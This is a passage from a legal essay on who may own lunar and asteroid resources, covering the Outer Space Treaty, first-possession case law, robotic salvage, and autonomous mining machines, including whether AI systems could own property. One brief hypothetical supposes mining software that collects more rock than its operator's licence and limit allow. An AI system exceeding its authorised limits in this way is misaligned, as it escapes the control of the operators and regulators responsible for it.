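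Some governments have objected to commercial title from the start. In 2020 the head of Russia's space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, called attempts to privatise the Moon illegal. In 2021 Indonesia told COPUOS that the common heritage principle applies to space resources. Russia and the Group of 77 have continued to object to the national laws, so nobody can reasonably claim that they consented by staying silent.

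The Artemis Accords are better evidence for the narrow reading than national laws, because far more states have joined them. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that an agreement about a treaty's meaning need not be legally binding, which weakens the common objection that the Accords are only a political commitment. The stronger objections are that the signatories stopped short of accepting private title and that at most 78 of the Outer Space Treaty's 118 parties have signed the Accords.

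Su sees a clear trend in recent practice towards treating resource exploitation as a freedom, and recommends that future rules avoid the controversial question of ownership. The trend is real, and practice that falls short of general agreement can still help interpret the treaty under Article 32, but it carries less weight and cannot bind states that object.

Relying on state practice to interpret the treaty also favours countries with space programmes. Most parties cannot mine the Moon, so they cannot show restraint by declining to mine it, and can only make statements at UN meetings in Vienna and New York. If interpreters gave most weight to physical acts, a handful of governments could change the meaning of a treaty that promises all states access "on a basis of equality". Objections from states without space programmes therefore deserve real weight.

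The present evidence favours the narrow reading on extraction, under which removing material and keeping it is not in itself national appropriation. The conduct of all four countries that have done this supports that reading. The evidence does not show that every party to the treaty must recognise a company's commercial title. Gawronski advised the United States to apply its 2015 law in a way that other parties would accept as a good-faith reading of the treaty, and suggested several ways of sharing the benefits, including a wealth fund for humanity. The United States has so far put more effort into collecting signatures than into following this advice.

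### "THE MOON IS OURS"

On 6 September 2026, President Trump posted "THE MOON IS OURS" on Truth Social with an American flag and no explanation (Open Magazine, *From ‘The Moon is ours’ to ‘Hormuz is American territory’*, 2026). Malashenko (2026) found in *Fact Check* that a longer text circulated two days later, which called the Moon "a U.S.A. territory" and mentioned rare metals, was satire.

Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, had made a similar remark in August 2025. Speaking of the part of the Moon with the best ice and sunlight, he said, "We want to get there first and claim that for America." Nelson and Schuman (2026) note in *Return to the Moon* that the remark caught the attention of space lawyers worldwide, because any lunar claim appears to conflict with Article II.

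Russia responded quite mildly to Trump's post. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov did not think Trump had "declared" the Moon American, according to Lenta.ru's *В Кремле отреагировали на слова Трампа о принадлежности Луны США* (2026). But he restated Russia's opposition to "privatisation" in space, as reported in Парламентская газета's *Песков* (2026), and called for cooperation there instead of confrontation.

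Trump's post has no legal effect on who owns the Moon. Article II rules out any claim of sovereignty, and the United States remains bound by the treaty unless it withdraws, which requires a year's written notice. American law has not changed either, and the 2015 act still disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. The post's unexplained slogan is neither clear nor specific as evidence of state practice, and it conflicts with the formal objection the United States made in 2025 to Colombia's claim over part of the geostationary orbit.

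American lawyers are still in an awkward position, because their case for private title depends on persuading other governments that a company can sell lunar soil without its country claiming the Moon.

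## First possession through a remotely controlled machine

Even if every government agreed that a company may own lunar soil, the company would still have to show how it became the owner. Japan's and Luxembourg's laws largely leave this to older property rules, and an American court would probably look to similar rules to decide whether a company had "obtained" its ice.

First possession requires physical control of an unowned thing and an intention to keep it. Someone who trips over a shell on a beach does not control it, and someone who picks it up and puts it back never meant to keep it. Epstein (2020) notes that early writers regarded the rule as natural law, which applied everywhere and needed no state to enact it. The rule is therefore attractive for the Moon, where no state may be sovereign, though a judge would still need a legal basis for applying it there.

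Supporters of common heritage would object that lunar ice already belongs to everyone. For those who reject that view, the difficult question is whether operating a machine remotely gives someone enough control over the ice to possess it.

### How much control is enough

Many American law students begin property law with a case about who owned a dead fox. They learn that people acquire wild animals only through possession. According to *Possessing Intangibles* (2022), the key question then becomes how to define possession.

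In *Pierson v. Post*, which New York's Supreme Court decided in 1805, Post was hunting a fox with hounds across unoccupied land when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed it and carried it off. Post sued and won, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Judge Tompkins held that pursuit alone gave Post no right to the fox. Post would have had to trap it, or wound it mortally while keeping up the chase, so that it could not escape. Tompkins wanted a clear rule because he thought disputes would never end if seeing or chasing an animal were enough to own it. Judge Livingston dissented, arguing that nobody would go to the trouble of hunting foxes if a bystander could take them at the last moment.

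Under *Pierson*, surveying a lunar crater from orbit or driving towards its ice would not make the operator an owner, because both would be equivalent to the chase.

Sunken cargo may be a closer comparison to ice than wild animals are, because it stays in place. In *Eads v. Brazelton*, an Arkansas case of 1861, Brazelton found a steamboat that had sunk in the Mississippi with a cargo of lead. He marked trees on the bank, fixed a buoy to the wreck and left to do other work. Months later Eads's crew arrived and began raising the lead. The state's supreme court held that Brazelton had never possessed it. To do so, the court said, he needed to keep a boat over the wreck, with the means to raise the lead, and persist in trying. A company that maps a deposit, plants a beacon and leaves would be in much the same position as Brazelton.

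A federal court in Massachusetts accepted much less control in *Ghen v. Rich* (1881). Whalers from Provincetown killed finback whales with bomb lances that carried each crew's mark. The whales sank at once and surfaced one to three days later, often far away, with the lance still in them. By local custom, anyone who found a whale on the beach sent word to Provincetown and received a small fee when the crew came for the blubber. In April 1880 a man named Ellis found Ghen's whale about 27 kilometres from where Ghen had shot it. Ellis ignored the custom and sold the whale to Rich. Judge Nelson ruled for Ghen, who had done everything practicable to secure the whale, and thought the trade would collapse if anyone who happened to find a whale could keep it.

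*Ghen* could be relevant when a mining robot piles up ore for another machine to collect a month later. The operator has let go of the ore, as Ghen let go of the whale, but a court might still protect a marked heap if miners generally respected such heaps. No one mines the Moon yet, so no such custom exists. Nelson relied on a practice that a local trade had followed for years, and one company's request that others keep away would be much weaker evidence.

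### Why the law rewards the first taker

Taking hold of something in public shows other people that it is no longer available. Crouch (2026) describes a similar function in patent law. Nobody can physically hold an invention, but the fiction that its first claimant possesses it settles competing claims, rewards investment and gives notice of who has the rights. If the law can recognize possession of an idea, it should be able to recognize possession through a robot arm on the Moon. But patents give notice through a public record, while a robot collecting material in a dark crater gives none unless its operator publishes the pictures. A company that has found good ice may prefer to keep the find secret.

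Another justification is that the taker has earned the thing through work. John Locke argued that people came to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. A mining company fits this description reasonably well, since its engineers may spend years building the machine, even if nobody does physical work when it digs. However, *Original Assignment of Private Property* notes that Locke's reasoning also let colonists treat land in America as free for the taking, although Native Americans lived there. Locke himself required takers to leave enough, and as good, for others. Miners could easily do this with ordinary lunar soil, but perhaps not with the best ice. The argument from labour may also fail to justify full ownership, because people who work hard can deserve a reward without deserving everything they extract.

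First possession is also easy to prove. A judge who can see which company has the ice need not compare the merits of every company that wanted it. Bell (2024), in *Title in the Shadow of Possession*, adds that property law must sometimes recognise control that people already have, or lose its relevance. This fits the Moon fairly well, since a company controls the ice in its robot's tank however courts on Earth rule. But the colonial objection to first-come rules also applies to Bell's argument.

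Epstein describes a trade-off, identified by Oliar and Stern, in when the law should recognise a right. If the law awards a resource too early, it may go to someone who never finishes the job. If the law awards it too late, too many people compete for something that only one of them can have. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, notes that economists blame the rule for wasteful races. Lueck also distinguishes possession of a whole stock from possession of a single flow, which in mining is roughly the difference between holding the deposit and holding one load of ore.

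Some scholars would rely less on first possession. *Principles of First Title* (Herstein, 2010) discusses Thomas Merrill's proposal to use accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of the property most prominently connected with it. On Earth that would often be the landowner, but no one owns land on the Moon.

### A robot on the wreck of the Central America

The closest precedent for a mining robot comes from the wreck of the SS Central America, which sank in a hurricane off South Carolina in September 1857. The ship was carrying commercial gold worth $1,219,189 at the time, as well as whatever gold the passengers had with them. According to Judge Russell (1992), in *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Atlantic Mutual Insurance Company*, the insurers paid the owners' claims and so became the owners of the gold. In 1858 two of the insurers hired an inventor to raise it with a submarine.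 The plan failed because nobody was sure where the ship was, and it lay about 2.4 kilometres down.

In the 1980s Thomas Thompson, an engineer from Ohio, raised money from local investors and set up the Columbus-America Discovery Group to find the wreck of the Central America. The group surveyed an area the size of Rhode Island by sonar and then chose the wrong target, according to Judge Hall (1995), who wrote the opinion in a later appeal. In 1987 the group brought up several lumps of coal and some pottery from a site some 50 kilometres from the wreck, and a court in Virginia ordered rivals to stay away from that site. The insurers later alleged that the group had misled the court to gain time, but the judges accepted that it had made an honest mistake. Even so, the episode is a good example of a court protecting a claimant too early.

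In September 1988 the crew tried another site and lowered NEMO, a six-ton robot. Its camera soon showed the ship's distinctive sidewheels to those in the control room above. NEMO could lift objects as small as a gold coin and as heavy as a ship's anchor. The group returned to court, and on 18 August 1989 it won exclusive control over the area around the wreck.

The trial court's 1989 ruling is the usual source for telepossession, which means possession through a remotely controlled machine with no person at the site. The wording of the test comes down mainly through secondary accounts, which describe four elements:

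- The claimant has located the object.
- It has live images of the object.
- It has robotic manipulators on or near the object, or can place them there, and people at the surface direct them.
- It has a present intention to control the object's location, which may include deliberately leaving the object undisturbed.

The test resembles the one in *Eads*, with a robot doing what the crew of a boat over the wreck would once have done. Live images and human direction matter because they let the people on the ship act through the robot, seeing what they are taking, deciding whether to take it, and reacting if something goes wrong. Allowing them to leave things undisturbed is more generous, but it makes sense for a historic wreck, because a careful team would otherwise have to remove everything at once to keep rivals away.

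Neither appeal opinion uses the word "telepossession". Russell describes the August 1989 order only as a grant of exclusive control over the area. Judge Smith (2015), in *Recovery Limited Partnership v. The Wrecked and Abandoned Vessell, S.S. Central America*, describes it as making the group first salvor, entitled to work without interference. The order therefore protected the group's operation but did not make the group the owner of the gold.

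### Finders and salvors

A company that sent a robot down to the wreck of the Central America won ownership of the sunken gold at trial but lost on appeal, because the gold might still belong to the insurers. Some accounts of telepossession still present the case as one in which the company won ownership by using a robot.

American courts apply two sets of rules to things that people recover from the sea. Under the law of finds, the finder becomes the owner, while under the law of salvage, the rescuer receives a payment and the original owner keeps the property.

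| | Law of finds | Law of salvage |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Things that never had an owner, or whose owner abandoned them | Property in danger that still has an owner |
| What the taker must intend | To own the thing | To save it |
| Control the taker needs | A high degree | Less than for finds |
| What the taker gets | Title | A reward, usually less than the full value |

Sweeney (1999), in *An Overview of Commercial Salvage Principles in the Context of Marine Archaeology*, explains that a successful salvor gets a lien, a claim against the property for payment, and that this lien ranks above most others if a court has to sell the ship. If no owner comes forward, the salvor may receive the property's full value.

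In August 1990 the trial judge in *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Sailing Vessel* applied the law of finds and awarded the group all the gold (Kellam, 1990). He reasoned that the insurers had abandoned the gold because they had done nothing to recover it since 1858 and had deliberately destroyed their records of the claims. No prudent company would destroy its proof of ownership if it still hoped to recover the property.

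The appeals court reversed this award two to one in August 1992. Russell found no evidence that the insurers had destroyed the papers deliberately, since documents can easily go missing in 134 years. If a previous owner appears in court, the finder needs clear and convincing evidence of abandonment, such as an express declaration by the owner. The court sent the case back with instructions to apply the law of salvage. Judge Widener dissented. He thought a century of neglect and the missing papers were enough to support Kellam's finding, and he would have let the group keep the gold.

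The judges disagreed about the insurers, but none suggested that using a robot weakened the group's claim. Russell said that the group could become "the finder and sole owner" of recovered parts of the ship, passengers' possessions and uninsured cargo, which nobody else had claimed. For a space mining company, this is the most useful passage in the case, because the court was willing to treat a group that was recovering objects by robot as their owner if nobody else had a better claim. The support is only implicit, though, because nobody had argued that a robot could not take possession for its operator.

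After the case returned to the trial court, the group received 90 per cent of the value of the insured gold, as a salvage award for rescuing other people's property rather than as its owner. Hall upheld the award in 1995, citing the group's 487 days at sea, more than 411,000 hours of labour and over $6 million of equipment. Each insurer also had to prove what it owned, and the group could keep any gold that no insurer proved it owned. The parties eventually settled.

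Later rulings confirm that salvors do not come to own objects merely because their robot recovers them. The group's successor recovered thousands more objects from the wreck in 2014 and asked for title to them, but Smith refused because salvage law still governed the wreck. In 2004 a trial court likewise rejected a claim to own objects raised from the Titanic since 1993, according to *R.M.S. Titanic, Inc. v. Wrecked & Abandoned Vessel*. However, courts sometimes do grant finders title, and a 1978 appeal upheld it under the law of finds, according to NOAA's *Treasure Salvors, Inc. v. Unidentified, Wrecked & Abandoned Vessel*. That case concerned a Spanish galleon from 1622, and Russell points out that the parties agreed its original owners had abandoned it.

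### What carries over to the Moon

Lunar ore has never had an owner (unless humanity as a whole counts as one), so a miner cannot be recovering it on an owner's behalf, and the reason for the 1992 reversal does not apply. Russell noted that courts traditionally applied the law of finds to things that nobody had ever owned, such as whales and fish, and ore fits that description. Old equipment is the nearest thing to a wreck on the Moon, and it still belongs to its owner under the Outer Space Treaty.

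A miner cannot automatically rely on the telepossession test, however, because the 1989 order protected the group as a salvor. Russell quotes an earlier judge's view that possession means "something less" in salvage than in finds. Live images and a robot arm nearby may be enough to keep rivals off a wreck for a while but not enough to make someone the owner of ore.

The test would also be too broad. If an operator could possess a thing by controlling its location and deliberately leaving it alone, a company could claim ice it had not yet dug up. Even most supporters of private title reject such claims.

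Miners do not need such a generous test. A robot that has shut soil in a container controls it more completely than Post would have controlled a mortally wounded fox. In NASA's 2020 purchase, the company's intention would also be clear, because it had agreed to collect the soil for sale. Rivals could still dispute the exact moment of possession if, say, one's machine knocked the scoop and spilled the soil before it reached the container. But once the container is shut, *Pierson* and the comments on unclaimed cargo in the 1992 opinion both support the operator's claim.

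Russell warns in the opinion that the law of finds encourages would-be finders to act secretly and hide what they recover, because whoever fails to establish possession gets nothing. That would also be a problem on the Moon. Salvage law rewards more open behaviour. A similar rule could suit people who believe that space resources belong to everyone, since a miner could receive a generous share for its work while the rest went to a common fund. But salvage also requires the property to be in danger, and lunar ice that has lasted for a very long time faces little danger except from mining itself.

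The court in Virginia also had advantages that a court hearing a lunar dispute might lack. Sweeney explains that admiralty courts, which deal with maritime cases, have jurisdiction only over maritime property. A judge can treat one small object from a wreck in international waters, even a lump of coal, as standing for the rest if the salvor brings it to the court's district. Marine Technology Magazine (2011) reports that the appeals court regarded salvage law as so widely accepted that courts around the world should recognise it. There is no comparable body of law for ore, and soil sold to NASA on the Moon might never reach a court's district.

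The people involved were also easier for a court to reach, because the group and its main rivals were Americans who could all appear before the same judge. An order against interference has little effect if the next robot belongs to a company in a country that does not recognise the court's authority.

Finally, the group had a crew on a ship directly above the wreck, who could watch the seabed and correct the robot almost at once. Other vessels could also see that someone was working there. A robot in a lunar crater will have no crew above it, but an operator on Earth would see pictures little more than a second old, which a court could sensibly treat as live. It would be much harder to treat pictures from a distant asteroid as live.

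Distance alone should not defeat possession, since nobody doubted that the Provincetown whalers had killed their whales just because the lance had left the boat. If a person on Earth directs a machine to scoop up a particular patch of soil, the machine is a tool much like the lance. This reasoning is less convincing when the operator has not chosen the soil and learns only later that the machine has taken it.

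## When the machine decides what to take

So far, people have helped choose everything that robots have brought back from space. Their role is shrinking, and several companies and agencies want machines that can find and dig up material with little or no help. This matters for ownership because first possession requires an intention to keep the thing, and a machine may have no intentions.

### Who chose the samples

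When Japan's Hayabusa2 visited the asteroid Ryugu, a signal took 33 to 40 minutes to get there and back (Tsuda, 2020, *Hayabusa2 mission status*), so nobody on Earth could steer the landings. For the first one, in February 2019, the team chose a spot with a radius of 3 metres. They had to guide the spacecraft down from 20 kilometres until its camera found a reflective marker at an altitude of 45 metres (Ono, Ikeda and colleagues, 2019, *Flight results of GNC system for artificial landmark acquisition in Hayabusa2 touchdown*). A pre-programmed sequence then took over. People also gave the go-ahead. Hasegawa (2019), in *Japan's asteroid probe Hayabusa2 set for final touchdown*, quotes the Japanese space agency announcing a "Go" decision for the second landing. Between 20 and 40 trained operators managed each low descent, but the spacecraft itself aborted some of these descents after detecting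 a fault.

NASA's OSIRIS-REx had slightly more autonomy when it touched the asteroid Bennu in October 2020. The team had picked the site, and the final "Go" commands left Colorado that morning (NASA, 2020). During descent, the spacecraft compared new images with a stored catalogue of Bennu's landmarks. According to OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020), it adjusted its own engine burns, and at 5 metres its software checked the predicted landing point against a hazard map to decide whether to touch down or back away. It could call off the landing but could not sample a different site.

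Software has begun to help choose the material that China's lunar missions collect. Operators of Chang'e-5 confirmed each scooping point by hand and judged the height of the scoop from photographs. Chang'e-6 had about 14 hours for sampling, compared with 22 for Chang'e-5, because contact with the far side of the Moon is more limited. Xinhua's *China's Chang'e-6 lands on moon's far side to collect samples* (2024) reported that engineers expected to send about 400 instructions during sampling, down from about 1,000 for Chang'e-5.

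Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-based sampling implementation in the Chang’e-6 lunar farside sample return mission*, describe how the software picked places to scoop. It built a three-dimensional map of the ground within reach of the arm, marked the rocks and pits, and gave each possible point a penalty:

penalty = slope + closeness to hazards + sideways tilt + closeness to the edge of the usable area

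The four terms had equal weight. A search program found ten points with low penalties, operators used them to set the sampling plan, and the arm scooped at and around three of them. None of the terms measured what the soil was made of. The software looked for safe places to dig after people had already decided that soil from the landing site was worth collecting.

### Rovers and mining robots

Rovers have had more freedom in driving than in collecting. For 28 years, human planners set the waypoints for NASA's Mars rovers. In December 2025, AI set them for two drives by the Perseverance rover, of 210 and 246 metres, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, the laboratory that runs the rover for NASA. JPL engineers used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, to study images from orbit and lay out a route. They tested the commands on a virtual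 copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The rover made further choices of its own, and JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows why it took one path over others.

The AI chose only the route, though, not which rocks to keep. A program called AEGIS comes a little closer to making that choice, because it selects rocks for a rover's laser to analyse and does so without waiting for instructions. *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of software that can identify targets and make quick decisions where signals are slow.

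Li and colleagues note that the rovers deployed so far have been mobile laboratories equipped for small samples. The next machines have more to do with mining. NASA's IPEx excavator is meant to dig and carry lunar soil in bulk, and its VIPER rover is meant to map water ice using a drill. Li and colleagues list both among robots planned for 2026 to 2030. The company Interlune is working on harvesting helium-3 from lunar soil, and another company, AstroForge, wants to mine platinum-group metals from asteroids.

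AstroForge describes its next spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, as autonomous and advertises a 2027 launch to meet an asteroid. It also plans a separate mission that year, Autonomy-1. Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that the company intends Autonomy-1 to complete everything after separation from its rocket without any commands from the ground. That would be full autonomy in flight, which does not necessarily involve mining.

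| Mission | What people decided | What software decided | Degree of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang'e-5, 2020 | Each scooping point and the height of the scoop | Little about where to scoop | Mostly remote control |
| Hayabusa2, 2019 | Landing spot and go-ahead | Final approach, and whether to abort | Supervised autonomy |
| OSIRIS-REx, 2020 | Landing site and go-ahead | Course corrections, and whether to touch down | Supervised autonomy |
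| Chang'e-6, 2024 | Sampling plan | Ten candidate points and fine positioning | Supervised autonomy |
| Perseverance's AI-planned drives, 2025 | Whether to send the route | Waypoints, and the path between them | Supervised autonomy, for driving only |
| Autonomy-1, planned for 2027 | Goals before launch | Everything after separation | Full autonomy, for flight |

The boundary between supervised and full autonomy is less sharp than it appears in the table. Somebody approves a plan even for a fully autonomous mission, but the plan may be as vague as "bring back 100 kilograms of metal-rich rock". The vaguer the plan, the more general the operator's intention, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about how general an intention can be and still count.

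### The machine as a trap

One view is that an autonomous miner is a tool, so its operator owns what it collects, just as a trapper owns what a trap catches. The trapper does not know which animal will come or when, but intends to catch whatever does, and this general intention covers each catch.

Long before there were robots, courts accepted that people could possess what their equipment caught. The majority in *Pierson v. Post*, the New York fox case, treated catching animals in nets as a way of possessing them. In *State v. Shaw* (1902), men had taken fish from unattended trap nets in Lake Erie, and argued that nobody owned the fish because they could still have swum out through the opening. Ohio's Supreme Court held that the nets gave their owners enough control for the taking to be theft, even though the owners had neither seen nor chosen those fish.

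Roman law offers a closer parallel, though it comes from slavery. Slaves often managed a fund called a *peculium*, which legally belonged to the master. According to the jurist Paul, in the sixth-century collection called the *Digest*, a master gained possession of things a slave acquired for the fund even without knowing about them, because letting the slave run the fund counted as consent in advance. Another jurist, Papinian, gave the practical reason that masters would otherwise have had to check the fund's dealings constantly. An operator who waits 40 minutes for each reply from a robot on an asteroid has much the same problem supervising what it takes.

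But Paul also required the person who took possession for someone else to understand what possessing meant, so a master who sent an insane slave to take possession of something gained nothing. A machine without a mind fails this test. Supporters of the tool view can accept this, because they compare the machine to a trap, which has no mind either.

Fishers own what they catch in drift nets, even though the nets move with the current, because they set the nets and meant to keep the catch. This responds to a better objection to the trap comparison, which is that an autonomous miner chooses its own ground while a trap stays where the trapper put it.

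The first Hayabusa mission, to the asteroid Itokawa, is the best evidence from space. The spacecraft landed twice in November 2005, but neither time did it fire the projectile meant to knock material loose. Tasker, Connolly and Tachibana (2026), in *The science from asteroid sample return missions*, recount that it left without anyone knowing whether it had a sample, and that controllers then lost contact for seven weeks. When scientists in Japan opened the container after the capsule returned in 2010, they found thousands of tiny particles. It would be very strange to say that nobody owned those particles until then. People had chosen the landing sites, so the mission was not fully autonomous, but Japan's claim to the sample hardly depended on knowing that it existed.

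The American statute fits the tool view well. It gives a citizen title to a resource "obtained", without requiring that anyone selected it or knew about it. The citizen must be "engaged in commercial recovery", which describes a business and does not require a decision about each rock. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, also treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

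In Luxembourg, where the ordinary rules of possession apply, a judge could infer the company's intention to own the resources from the mission programme it submitted when applying for authorisation.

### Waiting for a person to adopt the taking

A stricter view is that possession requires human direction. The telepossession test from the *Central America* case relied on people who watched live images and controlled the robot's arms. On this view, if nobody does either, the machine has only moved rock, and nobody gains title until a person learns of the taking and decides to keep the rock.

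*Keron v. Cashman*, a New Jersey case from 1896, gives this view some support. A group of boys found an old stocking and hit each other with it until it burst, revealing money inside. The court divided the money equally among them because the boy who first picked up the stocking had not meant to possess its hidden contents. But the boys were not looking for money, whereas a mining company sends its machine to collect ore. The case is more relevant to unexpected finds, such as a lump of platinum picked up by a machine sent for ice.

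The practical arguments for requiring a person to adopt the taking are stronger. A taking that no human knows about can hardly give rivals the notice that possession is supposed to give. If a company gained title only once a person adopted the taking, somebody would always know what the company owned and could be asked about it. Machines also could not acquire property faster than people could track it.

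Agency law has a similar procedure called ratification. Someone can approve an act that another person did on their behalf without permission, and the law then generally treats the act as authorised from the start. A court would have to extend this rule to software, since a program is not an agent under the *Restatement*. Ratification under the *Restatement* also cannot take away rights that outsiders gained before the approval, so an operator who learned too late what its robot had taken could lose it to someone else.

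That gap is the main weakness of the adoption view, because it makes ownership depend on a working radio link. If two machines held identical sealed bags of ore, only the ore in the machine with a working transmitter would have an owner. A rival could even profit from jamming the signal. How much the operator has to know is also unclear. A message that reads "41 kg collected" might be enough, or the operator might have to see pictures of the rock.

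To adopt this view, an American court would have to read "obtained" as "knowingly obtained", a condition Congress did not include. A Luxembourg court could adopt it more easily, because the civil law tradition distinguishes physically holding a thing from intending to own it. But the court would still have to explain why the company's intention when it launched the machine was not enough.

### Ore as the machine's yield

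Accession does not depend on the owner's intention. A cow's owner also owns its calf, even without knowing that the cow was pregnant. On the same principle, ore would belong to whoever owned the machine that extracted it. An asteroid has no landowner, so the machine is the most obvious property connected with the ore.

This approach has advantages for autonomous mining. Ownership of the resources would not have to wait until the operator learned that the machine had taken them, and a judge would not need to determine anyone's intent. Ownership of the machine is also fairly easy to establish, since the Outer Space Treaty preserves it in space. Luxembourg's Civil Code offers some suitable wording, because it gives the owner of a thing whatever that thing produces.

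However, a mining robot probably does not "produce" ore the way a cow produces a calf, because the ore was there before the robot arrived. A fishing net is a closer comparison. Someone who borrows a net owns the fish they catch and has to return only the net. Similarly, a firm that rents out an excavator does not own the coal its customer digs. Accession therefore works well when the operator owns the machine, but the tool view gives the same result. When someone else owns the machine, accession probably gives the ore to the wrong party.

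The American statute gives title to the citizen engaged in recovering the resource, whether or not that citizen owns the equipment. An owner who only supplied the machine would not gain title under it.

### Whether the AI system could be the owner

Under current law, an AI system cannot own ore, even if it found the ore and decided to take it. An owner needs legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties, which humans and companies have but AI systems do not. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that expressly rule out personhood for AI. The American space resources statute gives rights only to people and companies, and Luxembourg's property law likewise recognises only people and legal entities.

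Legislators could change this without believing that the AI had a mind. Companies are legal persons without having minds. Indian courts let Hindu deities own temple property, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. A legislature could also give legal personality to an AI system that had insurance and a registered human representative. The system could then keep its ore, pay its debts and go on working after the company that launched it had closed.

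But the river and the deities have human guardians who act for them, and an owner has duties as well as rights. If an AI system owned the ore and owed the debts, the people who deployed it could take the benefits through contracts, while anyone they harmed could sue only the system. Insurance would cover those claims only up to the policy limit.

A company run by AI agents is a more practical arrangement. The company would own the ore, while the agents planned its missions and negotiated its sales. The American statute does not require humans to make a company's decisions. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human but gives limited liability companies much more freedom. In 2015 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that such a company could end up with no human members and be bound to follow an algorithm's decisions. His reading of company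 law is untested, and many American statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period.

Luxembourg requires two experienced managers, which rules out a company with no humans, but the managers could still leave most of the work to AI agents.

Making a company the owner does not entirely remove the problem of intent. Courts normally attribute to a company the intentions of the people who act for it, but here software would do most of the acting. The best answer is probably the same as for traps. People set up the company to mine asteroids and keep the proceeds, and that general purpose covers each load.

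### Why copyright is different

American courts have already refused to recognise an AI system as the author of a picture. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture made by his AI system, the Creativity Machine, listing the machine as author and himself as owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court noted that a copyright belongs first to the author, who must therefore be able to own property, and that the act treats machines as tools with owners. It added, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This left the Copyright Office's refusal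 in place but did not make the human-author rule a Supreme Court precedent.

If the copyright rule applied to mining, nobody would own what a fully autonomous machine took. But copyright depends on who created a work, and nobody creates ore. Copying a picture that has no copyright also leaves the picture intact, whereas if 100 kilograms of platinum has no owner, the next person to arrive can take all of it. The court's description of machines as tools with owners supports the comparison with a trap fairly well.

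Thaler also claimed the picture as a work made for hire, as an employer claims what an employee writes. The trial court replied that the machine never had a copyright to pass to him. A mining company that claimed its machine had acquired the ore and passed it on would invite the same objection. The company should argue instead that it acquired the ore itself, using the machine.

The appeals court did not decide whether making and using the machine made Thaler the author, because he had not raised that argument with the Copyright Office. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, also argued in the alternative that he owned the picture by accession. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left both questions open.

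### One bag of ore

Suppose a company sends a machine with instructions to find a metal-rich asteroid and collect 100 kilograms of rock. The machine picks an asteroid that nobody at the company had specified. It seals the rock in a bag and anchors the bag to the surface, since a loose pile could drift off in such weak gravity. Its transmitter fails before it can report, and the company hears nothing for six months. In the fourth month, a rival's machine finds the bag and takes it.

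If the machine is a tool, the company has owned the rock since the bag closed. Losing contact through a broken transmitter does not change this, because ownership normally lasts until the owner decides to give it up. An American court would probably find that the company had "obtained" the rock, and a Luxembourg court could reach the same result from the mission programme. The sealed bag is important evidence that the company had control of the rock. If the machine had left a loose heap that looked like the rest of the asteroid, the company would have trouble proving this.

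If a company gains title only when a person adopts the machine's taking, nobody owned the rock when the rival arrived. The rival would own it if its staff had directed their machine to the bag. If both machines were fully autonomous, the rock would belong to whichever company learned of its machine's haul first. A single report from the first machine before the fault could have reversed the result. Judge Livingston's complaint in the fox case applies here, since few companies would pay to search for good asteroids if a latecomer could lawfully take the bag.

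Under accession, the company owns the rock because it owns the machine that extracted it, so the rival gains nothing when its own machine picks up the bag. The AI system cannot own the rock under current law, so a court that held that only the system had taken anything would have to treat the bag as unowned, which would again favour the rival. A company run by AI agents would have the same claim as any other company.

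The tool view gives the most sensible result, as long as the machine has secured the rock and stayed within the mission the company gave it. The adoption view is right that somebody should know what machines are taking, but a state could require reports as a condition of the licence. A company that failed to report could then pay a fine without losing its ore to someone else.

### If the machine exceeds its licence

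Suppose the licence allowed only 60 kilograms. If the company ordered 100 anyway, it intended to have all of it, so under the tool view it possesses the whole bag. If the company set a limit of 60 and the software exceeded it, the company's general intention arguably did not cover the other 40. Papinian made a similar distinction: a master possessed what a slave acquired outside the fund only if he knew about it.

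On the adoption view, the company could choose whether to keep the extra rock, but keeping it would also mean accepting responsibility for the breach. Accession would give the company all 100 kilograms regardless.

The statutes matter more here than the theories do. Under American law, title depends on compliance with other laws, so a court might deny the company title to the extra 40 kilograms. In Luxembourg, title does not depend on the licence, so the company could face a penalty and still claim the rock.

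Even a company without good title could have a better claim than its rival. In *Anderson v. Gouldberg* (1892), a man had logs that had apparently been cut on someone else's land without permission, and other people took them from him. Minnesota's Supreme Court let him recover because the people who took the logs had no better right to them than he did. If a court applied the same rule in space, a rival that took material from the company could not defend itself by arguing that the company had breached its licence, since the breach would be a matter between the company and the state that authorised it.

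### If another firm owns the software

Operators already use other firms' software to plan missions. Claude helped plan drives for the Perseverance rover, but this gave Anthropic no obvious claim to any rock the rover later collected. On the tool view, leased software is part of the tool, so the company running the mission owns the ore unless its contract provides otherwise.

The case is harder if the supplier runs the software on its own computers, chooses the asteroid and receives the reports, because the supplier might then be the real operator. Both firms could argue in an American court that they were "engaged in commercial recovery". In Luxembourg, the company that holds the authorisation would have the better argument, because it is not allowed to apply for one on another firm's behalf.

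The adoption view adds a complication because the supplier's staff might learn of the haul before the mining company does. Whether their knowledge counted would depend on whether they were acting for the mining company. Accession works worst because one firm owns the hardware that dug up the rock, the other owns the software that chose it, and it is unclear which of the two is more closely connected with the ore. The firms can avoid most of these problems by agreeing before launch who will own what the machine collects, but their agreement would not bind a rival.

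### If the operator goes bankrupt

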